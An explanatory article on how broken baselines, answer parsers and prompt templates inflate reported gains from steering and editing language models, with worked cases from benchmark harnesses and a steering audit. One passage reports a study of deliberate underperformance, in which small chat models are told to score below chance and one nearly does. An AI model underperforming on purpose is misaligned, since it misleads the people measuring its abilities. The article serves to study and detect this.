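# How broken baselines and answer-format failures inflate reported gains from steering and editing language models

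## Chance, baselines and the ways a model's answer is scored

Researchers can change what a large language model does without retraining it from scratch. They can add numbers to its internal activations while it runs (steering), alter a few of its weights (editing), train it a little further, or send it a second prompt. Any such change is an *intervention*. To see whether an intervention worked, researchers usually give the model the same test with and without it. The score without it is the *baseline*, and the reported gain is the difference between the two scores.

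The reported gain depends on the baseline as much as on the intervention. A baseline can be far too low because the prompt was in the wrong format for the model, or because the scoring code could not find the answers in the output. Any change that happens to fix the format will then seem to have greatly altered what the model knows or does. The possible size of this error depends on the model's output and how the software scores it.

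### Tokens, templates and interventions

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes one number, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. To produce text, the software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. No step in this process marks out an answer, so whoever runs a test has to decide where to look for one.

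Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of huge amounts of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then tunes the base model on instructions paired with good responses, which produces a chat (or instruct) model. Each pair follows a fixed layout called the chat template, which puts special markers at the start of the user's turn and the assistant's. A *prompt template* is all the fixed wording and markers around a question, including the chat markers. Omitting the chat template gives a chat model input unlike its post-training conversations, while including one may give a base model markers that never occurred in its training text.

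Even when a base model answers with a clear letter, the answer is hard to interpret. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that textbooks deliberately include wrong answers, followed by an explanation of the mistake. A base model might therefore continue a question with "C" and go on to explain why C is incorrect. Scoring code that keeps only the letter would record an error, although the model was only producing plausible textbook prose. Chan and colleagues concede that pre-training data often includes instruction examples, so the line between base and chat models is blurry. They are still right that a wrong letter is much better evidence of missing knowledge if the model was trained to try to answer correctly.

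Steering leaves the weights alone. In the usual version, which Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, take as their starting point, the software changes the model's hidden state at one layer while it generates:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers the layer holds for the current token, v is the *steering vector*, a list of the same length, and α sets the strength. To build v, researchers run the model on texts related to the desired behaviour and average the hidden states, sometimes subtracting the average for contrasting texts. When Ye and colleagues varied only the source text and the position where they read the hidden states, and kept the best setting for each choice, average success across three models ranged from 0.198 to 0.476. They counted an output as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and was normal, readable text.

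*Model editing* changes the weights, usually to alter a single fact. ROME, a method described in *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), searches for the layers on which a factual answer depends and adds a "rank-one" matrix to one weight matrix there. If W becomes W + ukᵀ, the output for an input x changes from Wx to Wx + u(kᵀx). The output moves along u by an amount that depends on how well x lines up with k, so the edit is similar to a steering vector applied only to certain inputs.

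Suppose an edit is meant to change the answer to "Where does Watts Humphrey work", an example from *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026). *When control meets large language models* (2026) gives three standard criteria for success. The edit should change this answer (reliability), change it for rephrasings of the question too (generalisation), and leave unrelated answers unchanged (locality). Testing any of these requires reading the model's answer correctly.

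### Three verdicts on one question

The software that does this reading is called an *evaluation harness*. It builds the prompts, runs the model, extracts the answers and computes the scores. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) maintain a widely used harness, lm-eval, and describe how it works in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

In an invented example, a chat model that usually answers in full sentences is asked which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere. The options are A (oxygen), B (nitrogen), C (carbon dioxide) and D (argon).

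With *likelihood scoring*, the harness computes the probability of each option's whole text as a continuation of the question. For an option y with m tokens after a prompt x, it adds up the log probabilities:

log P(y|x) = log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Say the harness shows the question without the lettered list, and the probabilities are 0.50 for nitrogen, 0.30 for oxygen, 0.05 for carbon dioxide and 0.02 for argon. The harness picks nitrogen, and the model gets the point. (Each extra token can only lower the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Some harnesses therefore divide by the number of tokens or bytes, and this can change the winner.)

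With *first-token scoring*, the prompt includes the lettered list, and the harness compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. Our model is about to write a sentence, so "The" gets 0.93, "A" gets 0.03, "B" gets 0.02 and the other letters get less. The harness compares only the letters, so it picks A and the model scores no point.

The remaining way to score a model is to let it write out its answer and run a parser over the text. If the model writes "The air is mostly nitrogen," a parser that looks for a single letter finds none, and most harnesses would count the answer as wrong. A parser that also accepted the option's text would have counted it as correct. When the parser can't get an answer from an output, that is a *format failure*, and the share of outputs from which it can is the *parse rate*.

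The scoring method can greatly change a model's result. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open base model, on the school science questions of ARC-Easy. It scored 72.4% when the evaluation harness compared the texts of the options and 26.5%, about what guessing would give, when it had to answer by letter. After reading the completions, they attributed the low score to the model's failure to follow the format.

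A chat model's score can depend on whether its answer is taken from the first token or from the text it writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge. For Llama2-7b-Chat, they gave different answers on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 41.0% from the text but 34.9% from the first token. For a Mistral model that kept to the format better, the scores were nearly equal (53.6% and 53.2%). *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a wider gap for Gemma-7b-Inst, 50.8% against 30.2%. Text scoring doesn't always give the higher score, though. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in the "moral scenario" subject, so text scoring failed completely there, while first-token scoring still produced choices.

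Newer models have the same problem. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, gave Qwen3 models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice item, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, nearly all the probability went to the letter "A", because the model was about to answer the quoted item. The five permitted numbers together had a probability of about 5 in a trillion. The scorer still rescaled those five probabilities to add up to one and reported the result as a forecast.

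Guo and colleagues call the total probability on the permitted options the *option mass*. When they started the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about", the forecasts' average AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.62. AUC here is the chance that a case the reader got right ranks above one the reader got wrong. Without the option mass or the raw output, someone could easily have mistaken this gain for a new skill. Low option mass is only a warning, since in another of their tests the small probabilities on the permitted options, once rescaled, did rank answers better than chance.

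According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring is more common during pre-training, and matching generated answers is standard after post-training. Commercial models often allow only the second method. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) read answer letters from generated text partly because several of their models don't expose probabilities. They acknowledge that this may mix knowledge with skill at following instructions, but argue that a useful model needs that skill anyway. Their argument is reasonable for comparing products, but weaker for testing whether a steering vector changed what a model knows. Parsers can also extract different answers from the same output. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), one rule picks up an answer from the middle of a model's reasoning and misses the final answer stated after it.

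### What guessing would score

The *chance level* is the expected score from random guessing. With k options it is 1/k, so 25% with four. If the number of options varies between questions, the chance level is the average of 1/k over all the questions. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, has 2 to 13 options per question, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives its chance level as 22.6%.

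A model can beat random guessing without reading the question. If B is the right answer to 40% of the questions on a four-option test, a model that always answers B scores 40%, while random guessing averages 25%. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) reports this *majority-class* score next to the chance level for that reason. An intervention that only made a randomly guessing model always answer B would raise its average score on such a test by 15 points without improving its ability to answer the questions.

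Scores also vary with the sample of questions, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators report how precise their scores are. If a model guesses at random on n questions, with probability c of getting each one right, the standard error of its score is √(c(1 − c)/n). With 500 four-option questions, that is about 1.9 percentage points, so the model will score between 21% and 29% about 95% of the time.

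### How a capable model scores 12%

Now suppose a model scores 12% on those 500 questions, almost seven standard errors below chance. It looks as if it were worse than ignorant. But suppose also that the parser could read only 100 of the 500 outputs, and that 60 of those 100 answers were right. If unreadable answers count as wrong, then

score = p × a

where p is the parse rate and a is the accuracy among parsed answers. Here that is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The score falls below chance whenever p < 1/(k·a), which in this case means a parse rate under about 42%. Even a model that is never wrong drops below chance once the parser misses more than three quarters of its answers, and for a pure guesser any systematic loss at all is enough.

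A steering vector that only made every answer readable would raise this model's score by 48 points, to about 60%, without changing any answer. The whole gain would be *format margin*, the part of a gain that comes from items readable only before or only after the intervention.

Leaving out the 400 unreadable answers gives a baseline of 60%, but this assumes that they are correct as often as the 100 the parser could read, which only an audit of the outputs could establish. Crediting them at the 25% chance rate instead gives (60 + 100)/500, or 32%. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) compared such scoring conventions on real data. For one model, Aya-Vision-8B, about two thirds of a 13.2-point gap between two families of Indian languages depended on how unreadable answers were counted.

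Some real results are more extreme than the invented numbers. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) studies the effects of removing words from prompts or asking for terse replies. On the five-option test CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.0% under a neutral prompt, and only 3.7% of its answers could be parsed. It scored 88.2% under a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a last line beginning "Answer:". Some of that difference may be due to the reasoning rather than the format, but the 1.0% score clearly doesn't measure what the model knows. The few answers that could be parsed were also a poor guide to the rest, since only 27% of them were correct (1.0 divided by 3.7).

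When Adeyemi and colleagues deleted articles, prepositions and other small words from the questions, Sonnet's score under the neutral prompt rose from 1.0% to 6.0%, a gain they treat as an artefact. In another of their comparisons, an instruction to answer in telegraphic style raised Gemma-4-E4B's score on science and mathematics questions from 36.5% to 71.9%, while its parse rate rose from 49% to 88%. Dividing each score by its parse rate gives roughly 74% and 82%, so most of the 35-point gain disappears. Adeyemi and colleagues decided to claim such gains only where the baseline parse rate was at least 95%, and 45 of their 80 combinations of model, test and condition fell short of that.

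### Other roads below chance

We can learn almost nothing about what a model knows from unreadable output, or from output that gives the same answer to every question. A model that always answers "Yes" scores 0% on a set of questions whose right answer is always "No" and 100% on a set whose right answer is always "Yes", so its score depends on how someone sorted the questions.

Misconceptions are different because the wrong answers depend on the content. The questions in *TruthfulQA* (2021) target popular falsehoods, and the larger models of that time were less truthful. A below-chance score on such questions is evidence that the model has learned the falsehood, but it may also have learned the correct fact and give it under another prompt. The questions were also selected adversarially against GPT-3, which lowers that model's score.

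Deliberate underperformance would be the most informative cause of a below-chance score. To score well below chance on purpose in a forced-choice test, a respondent has to recognise the right answers and avoid them, and clinicians use this logic to detect patients who fake memory loss. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) applied it to three small chat models with ten-option questions, where chance is 10%. Telling the models to underperform on purpose did not push any of them below chance in any of four subjects. Llama-3-8B mostly shifted towards the letters E and F, and its accuracy on physics questions whose right answer was E rose by 32.7 points. The instruction "Pick the least likely answer" worked much better. It reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy in economics from 54.6% to 2.4%, which is hard to do without some idea of the right answers. Cacioli still treats a below-chance score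 as compatible with avoidance rather than proof of it, since quirks of the options or of decoding could also produce one.

The cause of a below-chance score is sometimes unknown. In tests by Adeyemi and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B scored 19.9% on four-option ARC-Easy and 11.5% on five-option CommonsenseQA, even with the prompt that asked for an "Answer:" line. They report that their parse rates do not explain these scores.

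## How far scores move when only the test software or prompt changes

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that the same LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's investigation, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, traced the difference to the evaluation harness.

The leaderboard used lm-eval, while Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators published. Hugging Face ran both on eight models, along with a third harness, Stanford's HELM. All three presented five worked examples and then the question with its lettered options, in slightly different wording, but they scored the answers differently. The original code used first-token scoring on the four letters. HELM had the model generate an answer, so a model whose most probable next token was a stray word such as "Zygote" got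 no point. Lm-eval used likelihood scoring on each whole answer, including both letter and text ("C. The second pharyngeal arch").

| Model | Original code: letters (%) | HELM: generated letter (%) | lm-eval: whole answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

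Switching from lm-eval to the original code raises LLaMA-65B by 14.8 points, lowers Falcon-7B by 9.6, and moves Falcon-40B out of first place. Many researchers copy a baseline from someone else's paper, which has the same effect as switching harnesses halfway through an experiment. Hugging Face describes the reverse case, in which a team reproduces LLaMA-65B perfectly, compares its own 48.8% with the published figure, and concludes that it has ruined the training.

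Lm-eval's maintainers soon rewrote their MMLU code to match the original, but scores on other benchmarks still depended on the test setup. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. On the leaderboard, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B scored almost the same, 59.4% and 60.2%. In Meta's documentation for Llama 3, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%. The leaderboard compared the text of the answer options, while Meta used their letters.

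### Answers that the scoring code cut short or missed

The leaderboard had a plainer fault in DROP, a reading test whose answers often require counting or sorting. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* describes two causes. The scoring code rewrote a reference answer of 10 as "10.0" but left the model's "10" unchanged if a line break followed it, so the two did not match. The harness also ended every answer at the first full stop, so 12.25 became 12 and no model got any decimal answer right.

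Good models lost further points because they imitated the worked examples. After giving the answer, they started a new passage, and lm-eval counted everything up to the next full stop as part of the answer. When Hugging Face cut the stored outputs at the first line break instead, the DROP scores agreed well with the models' other results. Recovering the truncated answers would have required rerunning more than half the examples, so the company removed DROP from the leaderboard. These scoring problems occurred even though lm-eval had closely followed DROP's official scoring code.

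Mathematics scores had a similar problem for longer. The leaderboard's test used 1,324 of the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics, and a model had to finish with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Many models put their answer in a LaTeX box instead and received no credit. Even when the parser found an answer, it could reject 0.333333 where the reference was 1/3. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that re-evaluating all 3,751 models with a better parser raised the average score by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. Under the old parser, training a DeepSeek model to write the expected sentence would have raised its score by a similar amount, even if its mathematical ability had not improved.

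### Colons, spaces and templates

Scores also move when the harness stays the same and only the prompt's layout changes. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) used a grammar to generate equivalent layouts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The layouts differed in punctuation, spacing, capitalization and option numbering, while the questions and worked examples stayed the same. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points across LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. In a wider search over 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

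In one task, the model must identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains. Accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after "passage" and after "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Sclar and colleagues got these scores by ranking the probabilities of the valid answers, so no answer could be unreadable. A score so far below chance probably means that the colons made the model favor a label that was rarely right. When they scored the generated text instead, accuracy was higher with the colons (61.2%) than without them (33.2%).

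Generated text was generally the more fragile of the two, with median gaps of 12 to 28 points depending on the model. Format failures seem to account for much of this. For the Falcon models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with the share of outputs that matched any valid option, right or wrong. (The correlation mixes differences between tasks with differences between layouts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of layout.)

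Using one good prompt layout throughout doesn't solve the problem, because a layout that works well for one model may not suit another. Of two layouts, the same one scored better on both Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct, only 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A before-and-after comparison of an intervention such as instruction tuning may therefore favour either version by accident if it uses a single fixed prompt.

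*Mind the Gap* (2025) tests 15 models, including newer ones from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, and changes only how the test software handles one space. Many multiple-choice prompts end with "Answer:", and most tokenisers have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front. The software can either put the space in the prompt and look up the probability of the bare letter, or leave it out and look up the probability of the letter with the space attached.

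The second method gave every model a higher MMLU score, usually by less than 2.5 points, but this was enough to put Qwen 2.5 72B in first place instead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a description, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering MMLU questions, the difference between the two methods shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. Other layout changes could matter far more. Listing the choices before the question lowered the same model's score from 61.5% to 44.5%.

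Work from 2026 looks for the cause inside the model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets and ran small models from four families, the newest being Llama 3.2. The choice of template usually moved the logits more than the choice of question did. To explain this, they treat the log probability of the correct next token as a function of the hidden state h and approximate it with a straight line. If two prompts with the same meaning produce hidden states that differ by Δh, then

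|Δ log P| ≤ ‖∇ log P‖ · ‖Δh‖

where ∇ log P is the gradient with respect to h. In Llama-3.2-3B, ‖Δh‖ grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the bound on the right grew with it. A high upper bound permits a large difference without proving that there is one, and the straight-line approximation is only safe when the two hidden states are close together. The measured logits are better evidence than the derivation.

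Liu and Chu also used steering to force Δh to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity to prompts fell. If changing the activations can cancel the effect of a template, a steering vector could raise a score by compensating for a bad template, without changing what the model knows.

### Letters that contradict the written answer

Wang and colleagues compared first-token and written answers on MMLU. They also put 414 survey questions about public issues to six chat models, with the options in ten different orders. On the survey questions, Llama2-7b-Chat's first-token and written answers disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases, partly because the model often refused to give an opinion. The rate was 13.3% for the 70B version.

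Including an example of the answer format made matters worse for most models. The example ended with "Answer: C", and the first-token method then recorded C for Llama2-70b-Chat about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked it to start with a single letter. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly across the options. A researcher who looked only at the recorded letters could have mistaken this copying for the model's opinions.

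Identifying which option a model chose in a written answer also takes care. On hand-labelled outputs, simple string matching identified the chosen option 55% of the time, compared with 99% for a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained for the task.

Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, found gaps just as large among base models. Mistral-7B scored 38.5% on MMLU by letter, 52.8% by generated text and 59.7% by the probability of whole options. But for Llama2-7b-Chat, letter and text agreed on 81% of the questions, whereas Wang and colleagues had found agreement on half, and the two scores were nearly equal (41.3% and 40.0%). The higher agreement is probably due to the prompt Lyu and colleagues used for letters, which ended with "The correct answer is" and so made a letter a natural next token.

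*Look at the Text* concludes that written answers also change less when the prompt changes, except in a Mistral model whose letter choices and text mostly agreed. Evaluators have largely moved to scoring generated text. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) requires the model to produce the letter as text, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* describes sampling the letter, without worked examples, as the current way to run such tests. This method avoids the error behind the Qwen3 forecasts described earlier, but it makes the score depend on the parser.

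### The same outputs under two parsers

In *FAER*, an audit from October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the parser's effect separately. They had tried to improve Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by training it on selected examples of its own solutions. The training produced no detectable improvement, but they found a fault in their scoring. Their parser required a last line with four hash signs and a number, and it rejected correct solutions that put the hash signs inside a LaTeX box.

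Their first repair added a format instruction to the prompt and replaced the parser with one that takes the last number after the hash signs, or the last number anywhere if there are no hash signs. Parse rates had ranged from 72% to 88% across the untrained model and three trained versions, and all rose to 100%. Because they made both changes at once, they could not tell which was responsible.

Hu and colleagues ran the untrained model on 64 other problems with each prompt and applied both parsers to each set of outputs. On the outputs from the old prompt, the new parser raised the parse rate from 87.5% to 100% and accuracy from 73.4% to 82.8%. Because the text was identical, the 9.4-point gain in accuracy came entirely from the change in parser. The new prompt changed a quarter of the answers and shortened the average response from 269 tokens to 207.

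They then repeated the test on 512 fresh problems, with the analysis fixed in advance. Accuracy was as follows:

| | Old parser | New parser |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| New prompt | 84.6% | 85.0% |

Adding a line of formatting advice to the prompt raises arithmetic accuracy by 7.2 points under the old parser but lowers it by 0.8 points under the new one, where 27 wrong answers become right and 31 right answers become wrong. Almost all of the apparent gain came from making answers readable to the old parser. Someone who used only that parser might have concluded that the advice improves arithmetic.

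Changing both the prompt and the parser raises the score from 77.3% to 85.0%, but we can't tell from those two scores how much each change contributed. Nearly all of the gain appears if the prompt is changed first, and all of it appears if the parser is changed first. Either fix makes the other almost redundant, which is only visible with the results for all four combinations of prompt and parser.

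Changing only the parser raised the score by 8.4 points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 10.9), but this was for one small model on one test. The new parser accepts whatever number comes last, so it could occasionally credit a lucky match, and Hu and colleagues had not finished checking the disagreements by hand. Correcting a score by dividing it by the parse rate can overestimate accuracy. Here it would give 87.4%, above the measured 85.7%, because the answers the old parser couldn't read were right less often than the others.

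One training method favoured examples in the expected format. In one run, it raised the share of outputs with exactly the right last line from 60.2% to 90.2%. With a parser that could read every output, models trained this way scored between 76% and 78%, against 80.1% for the untrained baseline. A scorer that accepted only the exact last line would have given the untrained model at most 60.2% and the trained one at least 66.4%. It would have shown a gain of at least six points, even though training had, if anything, made the model slightly worse.

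### Small base models and lettered options

In Hugging Face's MMLU table, GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B scored close to the 25% chance level when they had to choose a letter, but 33% to 35% when lm-eval compared whole answers. Luck can't explain the higher scores, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which puts the standard error near 0.4 points.

To answer by letter, a model has to compare the options, track which letter belongs to the best one, and predict that letter alone. Gu and colleagues point out that this is an unnatural task for a model that has only learned to continue text. The full-text format, which they call "cloze", omits the lettered list and scores the likelihood of each answer's text. A small base model may well give "iron" the highest likelihood when asked what the Earth's core mainly consists of, but be unable to pick its letter from a list.

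The full-text format has its own faults. The model never sees the alternatives, so an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. Some phrases are also likely whatever the question. One correction scores an answer a to a question q by

log [P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:")]

which divides out how probable the answer would be with no question at all. Stronger base models usually do better with letters, perhaps because they can weigh the options against one another. Mistral-7B scored between 55% and 60% on ARC-Challenge in three published full-text evaluations, and 78.6% with letters when Gu and colleagues tested it.

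The OLMES standard fixes the wording, five hand-picked worked examples and the correction for each test. It also puts a space before each option's letter, so that the letter is the same token there as after "Answer:". Because models differ in strength, evaluators run both the lettered and full-text formats and keep the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies this rule to the base models it evaluates. The rule keeps a weak model from scoring at chance merely because it can't use letters, but the better score alone isn't enough for measuring an intervention. Extra training might teach a model to use lettered options. The baseline would then come from the full-text format and the later score from the lettered one, so part of the gain would come from the change of format. Publishing the scores for both formats before and after training would reveal this.

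Chan and colleagues build on their point about textbook answers with the more basic objection that base models aren't trained to answer correctly in either format, so any truth in their output is incidental. They compare this to testing whether an image classifier that doctors use to tell benign tumours from malignant ones can identify the patient's gender. It might do better on younger patients than older ones, but that wouldn't show that a classifier trained to recognise gender would have the same bias.

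A model can also reach a valid conclusion through a mechanism unrelated to logic. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work on one that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" by suppressing the name that has already occurred twice. The same mechanism would correctly complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, but it would also produce C after "All A are B. All C are B", where that conclusion doesn't follow.

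The objection is strong when someone takes a base model's errors as proof of what it can't do, but weaker against scores well above chance on factual questions. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the full-text test by Biderman and colleagues, which it could hardly have done unless training had made true answers more probable than false ones. That is a kind of knowledge, whatever the model was "trying" to do. Worked examples weaken the objection further, because after five correctly answered questions the most likely continuation is another correct answer. A score of 26% when the model answers by letter is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may only lack the habit of answering in that form. The same doubt applies to the baselines in reinforcement-learning studies, where the choice of template matters a great deal. If steering or a little training then raises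 the score to 40%, the score alone doesn't show whether the model has gained knowledge or the habit of answering by letter.

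## A steering vector that raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent

Like a better prompt or parser, steering can raise a score simply by making answers readable. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) audit steering in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. When they added a steering vector to a DeepSeek model, its accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on two reasoning tests. They conclude that the vector forced the model to write a label in the expected format without improving its reasoning. Their audit is fairly convincing for a small Llama model, but their explanation of the DeepSeek result conflicts with their own figures.

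### A model that always answered "entailment"

Yuan and Vlachos generated their main test from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each item has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails or contradicts the hypothesis. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Yuan and Vlachos prompted the model to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with its reasoning in one field and its label in the next.

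On 16,384 of these items, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time. It got 99.7% of the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions. Its overall accuracy was still 69.6%, because about 70% of the items were entailments.

Some of the contradictions are doubtful. In one rule, which supplies 2,088 of them, Alice is next to Bob, Bob is next to Charlie, and the model must reject "Alice is next to Charlie". But three people around a small table all sit next to one another, so the statement could be true. The marriage rule doesn't have this problem, and Llama missed all 2,869 of its items too.

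Yuan and Vlachos call the fault "contradiction blindness" and report it in most of the 18 models they tested. On their largest set of items, twelve models recognised fewer than 1% of the contradictions. But five of the twelve also scored below 5% overall, on a set where always answering "entailment" would score about 53%. Scores that low suggest unreadable answers, so part of the reported blindness is probably format failure.

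To build Llama's vector, Yuan and Vlachos took 100 contradictions that the model labelled correctly when it had worked examples, and 100 that it got wrong in the ordinary test. They averaged the hidden states of each group at layer 13 of 16, subtracted one average from the other, and added the result at a strength of 1.5 while the model generated its answer:

v = mean(h of successes) − mean(h of failures)

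h ← h + 1.5 · v/‖v‖

Since the right label is "contradiction" for all 200 items, every success ends in the word "contradiction" and every failure ends in "entailment". The vector may contain a difference between good and bad reasoning, but it certainly contains the difference between writing one word and writing the other. It may also pick up an effect of the worked examples. Adding successes and failures on entailment items would help to cancel out the label, but Llama got only about 30 of the 11,427 entailments wrong, which leaves few failures to average. (Elsewhere in the paper, the vector has the opposite sign, entailment minus contradiction. The steered model's shift towards "contradiction" fits the version given here.)

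Yuan and Vlachos first steered only on the contradiction rules. Their Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models all reached 100% accuracy on those rules, and answers on the other rules stayed the same because the models weren't steered on them. Anyone who knows in advance which items are contradictions could get the same score by labelling each one "contradiction". Yuan and Vlachos accept this and treat the result as a best case that no one could reproduce in practice.

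### Steering on questions the model already got right

A harder test applies the vector to questions the model already answers correctly. Yuan and Vlachos call this *cross-rule transfer*. They select rules on which the unsteered model scores at least 95%, steer it on every item from those rules, and count how many correct answers change to the label the vector is supposed to restore. The selected rules have to use the same labels as the failing ones. The locality tests common in model editing would miss a label bias, because labels such as "contradiction" are not plausible answers to trivia questions.

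For Llama, the two entailment rules qualified. On 500 items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and false contradictions rose from 2 to 298. Five random samples gave nearly the same result. A vector built from the model's own failures on MNLI, a widely used inference test with more natural sentences, also reduced accuracy on selected MNLI items from at least 95% to 35.4%.

Qwen-3.5-9B shows how much such a result depends on the choice of questions. On the same entailment rules, its steering vector raised accuracy from 45.2% to 74.2%. The vector pushes the model towards answering "entailment", which is always correct on these rules, so false contradictions fell from 270 to 129. Yuan and Vlachos don't count this as a valid audit because Qwen's baseline was too low. It is also unclear how a vector with that effect could have raised Qwen's accuracy on the contradiction rules from 41% to 100%.

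Llama's losses at a strength of 1.5 show that the vector did not correct its answers without causing other errors, but the vector may have been too strong. Suppose the logit for "contradiction" is 2 below the logit for "entailment" on real contradictions, and 6 below it on real entailments. The unsteered model will always answer "entailment", although its logits separate the two kinds of item perfectly. Adding 4 to the "contradiction" logit on every question would give 100% accuracy on both. This would still be a label bias, but a useful one, and it would mean that the unsteered model could already distinguish contradictions from entailments.

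Yuan and Vlachos tried several strengths to look for such a middle ground. They list these scores for steering on every item, where CLUTRR is a separate test about family relationships:

| Strength | Main test (%) | CLUTRR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 69.6 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 68.3 | 50 |
| 2.0 | 68.3 | 50 |

According to the paper's text, however, strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to recover the contradictions, and no strength recovers them without destroying correct entailments. An appendix says the perfect scores cover only contradictions. But the baselines of 69.6% and 50% must cover both contradictions and entailments, since Llama got no contradictions right. If the perfect scores also cover both, then weak steering corrected every error, and Llama's blindness to contradictions was only a badly placed threshold. If they cover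 only contradictions, a strength of 0.25 was still enough to recover all of them, contrary to the text.

The score of 68.3% is also hard to reconcile with the audit. To reach it, the model must have got at least 54% of the entailments right at that strength, even if it got every contradiction right. The audit found only 40.4% right in a sample from the same two rules. The fall from 99.6% is much too large for this discrepancy to explain away, but the paper does not show whether weaker steering would have done any harm.

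### Adding a constant to one label

If the vector only biases the model towards one label, a much cruder intervention should have the same effect. Yuan and Vlachos added 3 to the logit of the label they wanted, without changing the activations. This multiplies the odds of that label over the other by e³, or about 20, on every question.

The reason the two interventions might be equivalent is visible in the model's last step. The logit for a token is the dot product of the final hidden state h with a list of output weights u for that token. If steering adds s·v̂ to h, where v̂ is the vector scaled to length 1 and s is the strength, the gap between the labels changes by

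s · (u_contradiction − u_entailment) · v̂

No part of this expression depends on the question. It is exact only if the vector is added after the last layer. Here three more layers follow, so the alignment between v̂ and the difference in output weights has to be measured. Yuan and Vlachos describe the alignment as high but give no figure and leave the direct measurement to later work.

They compared the two interventions on 100 items each from CLUTRR, SpartQA (spatial relations) and ProntoQA (chains of deduction). Both interventions produced the same scores: 50%, 29% and 46% for Llama, and 56%, 60% and 22% for Qwen.

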